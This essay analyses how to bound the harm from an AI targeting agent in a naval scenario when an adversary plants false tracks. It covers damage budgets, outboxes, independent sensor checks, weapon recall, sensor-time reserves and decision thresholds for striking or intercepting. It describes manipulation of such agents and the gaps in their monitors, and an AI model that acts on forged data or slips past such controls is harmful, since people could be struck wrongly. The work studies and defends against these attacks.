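With W at 50 per strike, an adversary who makes 40 fishing boats appear hostile could still cause a loss of 2,000 in one night. A quota limits the total. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives every resource a damage score before deployment and charges it to a cumulative budget:

```
allow the action  only if  its damage score ≤ budget − damage already charged
```

If the operator sets a budget of 150 a night and counts each nomination as its worst-case loss of 50, the agent can make three nominations before it has to ask for a larger budget. The total worst-case loss falls from 2,000 to 150.

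The software must deduct each action from the budget before carrying it out, as *Bounded Agents* requires. *Agent Contracts* (2026) describes a monitor that counts what an agent has used after each step and halts it if it is over its limit, but acknowledges that this can't limit a single call. If that call launches a missile, the monitor can act only after the launch.

A quota does not prevent the first wrong strike. It also lets an adversary use up the night's quota with three false tracks before a real missile boat appears. The operator can renew the quota, but should do so only after reviewing how the agent used it.

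### Reversible steps first

Some steps in the coastal-box plan are easier to undo than others. Reading the feed leaves nothing to undo. Staff can recall a drone, but the camera time is lost and the enemy may have seen it. They can withdraw a nomination until someone acts on it, but they cannot undo a strike. *POLAR* (2026) also treats reversibility as a matter of degree. It works out the steps that would undo an action so that an approver can inspect them beforehand, and it would find none for a strike.

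*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same distinction to decide when an agent's actions take effect. Changes that the software can reverse go into a private copy of the system. Anything that would reach the outside world, such as a message, waits in an outbox. When the task is finished, the software examines all the steps together, then releases or discards the contents of the outbox.

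The tests of Cordon used 45 tasks in which an agent would break a rule, often by combining steps that each looked acceptable. Methods modelled on existing defences stopped 14 of the violations before they took effect, and Cordon stopped all 45. The typical violation was a secret leaking into a message, so the result doesn't measure protection against false values.

An outbox would still help the coastal-box agent, which now sends each nomination as soon as it reaches line 7. If the nominations were held until the end of the run, software could detect that there were 40 instead of the usual five, or that every ship had jumped eight kilometres in the same direction. Neither pattern is visible in a single nomination. If only one track among several is false, the outbox just delays the nomination, and W falls only if somebody uses the delay to check the track again.

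The rule has to cover what the image contains as well as the order of the steps. Nikolaou and colleagues can verify before an agent runs that its plan confirms a suspect computer before disconnecting it. The equivalent rule here would forbid a nomination until a sensor has observed the position. The coastal-box plan already obeys that rule even when the image shows empty water, because line 4 comes before line 7. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system that enforces conditions on both state and order while the agent runs, which is closer to what this plan needs.

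The final look at the target before weapon release should come from a sensor that shares no source of error with the track. The adversary then needs a false value that is consistent with both. A camera would reveal a fishing boat, so the fishing boat drops out of the admissible set. A good decoy stays in the set, but bombing one wastes only a weapon. A fishing boat at eight knots travels about 500 metres in two minutes, so one could still reach the target area between the look and the impact. Strictly speaking, W is therefore still 50, although the adversary would now have to time the boat's arrival.

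### What a second check costs

Checks also reject true nominations. Suppose 10 of 100 nominations are false, and a check passes 95% of true ones and 5% of false ones.

| Checks | True nominations left | False nominations left | Share that is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| One | 85.5 | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| Two, independent | 81.2 | 0.025 | 0.03% |
| One, which the false values can pass | 85.5 | 10 | 10.5% |
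| Two, of which the false values can pass the first | 81.2 | 0.5 | 0.6% |

The first two checked rows apply when faults are random. In that case, a single check removes most of the false nominations. Adding a second removes less than half a false nomination and loses about 4.3 true ones, or nine true nominations for each false one. A commander who thinks a wrong strike is 20 times worse than a missed one should still add the second check, but one who thinks it is only five times worse should not.

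The last two rows describe an adversary who has built the false values to pass the first check. On its own, that check now makes the results slightly worse, because everything it rejects is true. Adding the second check removes 9.5 false nominations along with the same 4.3 true ones, which is worthwhile by almost any standard. The case for a second check therefore depends mainly on how likely deception is, and a trial with random errors would make the check look not worth adding.

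The calculation assumes that the second check is separate from the first. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that people carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting cycle. That would help if the reviewers consulted new information at each stage.

### Calling a weapon back

Some weapons can turn away or destroy themselves in flight. One that flies at 800 kilometres an hour takes 15 minutes to cover 200 kilometres, which leaves time for a correction after launch if the message reaches the weapon.

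In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue that testers should be able to show that an authorised correction reaches everything that depends on the corrected data within the time the mission allows. If the owner of the feed withdraws a track, the withdrawal has to reach the outbox, the target list and the weapon. The software therefore needs a record of which nominations used that track. Richard and colleagues report that agents in service rarely keep such records for the items in their memory.

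The effect on W depends on what the weapon does when it receives no signal. If it continues unless someone calls it off, an adversary can leave W unchanged by blocking the radio link. If it continues only while it receives fresh permission, blocking the link prevents the wrong strike, but also prevents every strike on a real missile boat. When the target boat will still be there tomorrow, requiring fresh permission is clearly better.

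### Sharing out camera time

For `task_sensor`, the loss to measure is the number of looks that go to false tracks instead of real ones. Suppose the drone can make 40 looks a day, and the feed contains 20 real tracks and 60 false ones. If the agent shares the looks equally, each track gets half a look, so the real tracks get 10 looks instead of the 40 they would get without the false ones.

The operator could instead reserve 30 looks a day for corroborated tracks, those that a second source also reports, and leave 10 for the rest. If a second source reports every real track and no false one, the real tracks get 30 looks a day however many false tracks the adversary adds. With 600 false tracks, dividing the looks equally among all tracks would give the real ones about 1.3 a day.

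| How the 40 looks are shared | Real tracks that look corroborated | False tracks that look corroborated | Looks at real tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | any | any | 10 |
| 30 reserved | 20 of 20 | 0 of 60 | 30 |
| 30 reserved | 12 of 20 | 0 of 60 | 31.2 |
| 30 reserved | 20 of 20 | 60 of 60 | 10 |
| 30 reserved | 5 of 20 | 30 of 60 | 7.6 |

The third row is less favorable than it appears because the real tracks get very unequal coverage. The 12 corroborated tracks get two and a half looks a day each, while the other eight share 10 looks a day with 60 false tracks and get about one look a week each. A boat detected by only one sensor may be the one that most needs a look.

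In the last two rows, the adversary can forge the corroboration. When all 80 tracks appear corroborated, they share all 40 looks and the reserve has no effect. In the last row, most of the reserve goes to the forged tracks, and the real tracks do worse than they would with no reserve. Two commercial feeds that repeat the same ship's broadcast could produce this result.

A cap on each track limits the damage further. If the agent drops a track once a look shows empty water, each false track uses up one look. With looks shared equally among tracks, the agent would expose 30 of the 60 false tracks on the first day, and the real tracks would get 16 looks instead of 10 on the second. This works only while the drone's position data is accurate and the adversary adds no new false tracks.

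*Persistent Billable State* (2026) studies a similar attack on commercial agents, meant to run up the owner's bill. Its strictest settings allow two tool calls per turn and ten in all. A separate spending cut-off stops later calls but can't recover the cost of the call that triggered it. A drone's flight time can't be recovered either, so the agent should deduct each look from the quota before the drone leaves.

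Richard and colleagues raise another difficulty, in a scenario where an agent chooses which sensors to task according to the gaps it sees in the picture. The agent's choices also determine which of its own mistakes anyone could discover. Reserving a few of the 40 looks for a person to direct, or for places where the feed shows nothing, would provide a way to find a missile boat that the feed lists as neutral, while leaving most of the looks to the agent.

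### When refusing to act does harm

Under all these measures, the agent doesn't act when something looks wrong. This is not necessarily safe, because an adversary can cause it deliberately. A missile boat that looks like a fishing boat, sits beside a hospital or produces conflicting reports may survive because the checks work as designed.

In a related attack, which Nikolaou and colleagues call suppression, a security agent never isolates the computer it should isolate. They catch it by checking that every path through the plan eventually reaches the necessary tool call. That check can't protect the coastal box, because its plan loops over hostile tracks and the loop may correctly run zero times on a quiet day. A feed that falsely lists every missile boat as neutral produces the same empty loop.

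The rule for combining sources determines which of the two errors a compromised source can cause. The table ignores ordinary sensor errors.

| Rule | Can one compromised source cause a false strike? | Can it prevent a real one? |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two sources must confirm | no | yes |
| Either of two sources is enough | yes | no |
| Two of three sources must confirm | no | no |

Two of three is the best rule if three separate sources exist. With only two, the commander has to decide which error is worse. Let q be the probability that the threat is real, F the loss from acting when it isn't, and M the loss from not acting when it is. Acting has the lower expected loss when:

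```
q × M  >  (1 − q) × F,    which means    q  >  F / (F + M)
```

The losses in these three cases are invented:

| Decision | F | M | Act if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike a boat that may be a ferry | 200 | 10, as it can be found again | 95% |
| Intercept a missile over water closed to aircraft | 1, a wasted interceptor | 200, the ship's crew | 0.5% |
| Intercept a track that may be an airliner | 300 | 200 | 60% |

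For most offensive strikes, then, the agent should refuse when in doubt. The boat in the first row will probably appear again, and the agent can keep watching it. A refusal should send the track to a person or back to a sensor, because the adversary wants the track to disappear unnoticed. The case for refusing is weaker if the boat is about to launch its missiles, since M then includes whatever they would hit.

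Refusal can be the worst choice against an incoming missile. A missile that travels at 300 metres a second from 30 kilometres away arrives in 100 seconds. If an interceptor needs 40 of those seconds, the crew has a minute to find out more. NDTV reports that, according to the Pentagon's unpublished targeting doctrine, the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This argument is strong for the second row of the table but weak for the first, where the attacker usually chooses the pace.

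An adversary can also exploit a low threshold by sending false missile tracks until the ship runs out of interceptors. The measures that suit a strike need adjusting here. A nightly quota on interceptors would be dangerous if it stopped the last shot at a real missile, but the ship can keep some back for tracks that two separate sensors report. It can also start with steps that do little harm if the track is false, such as turning, jamming or launching decoys, and hold the interceptor until the last moment it would still work.

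At that moment, the ship should fire by default if the track is over water closed to aircraft. The third row describes the situation of the *Vincennes*, where the track might be an airliner and a weak report of a hostile aircraft doesn't reach the 60% threshold. In that case, the ship should hold fire at the deadline and rely on its jamming and decoys, even though the crew may be harmed if the threat is real.
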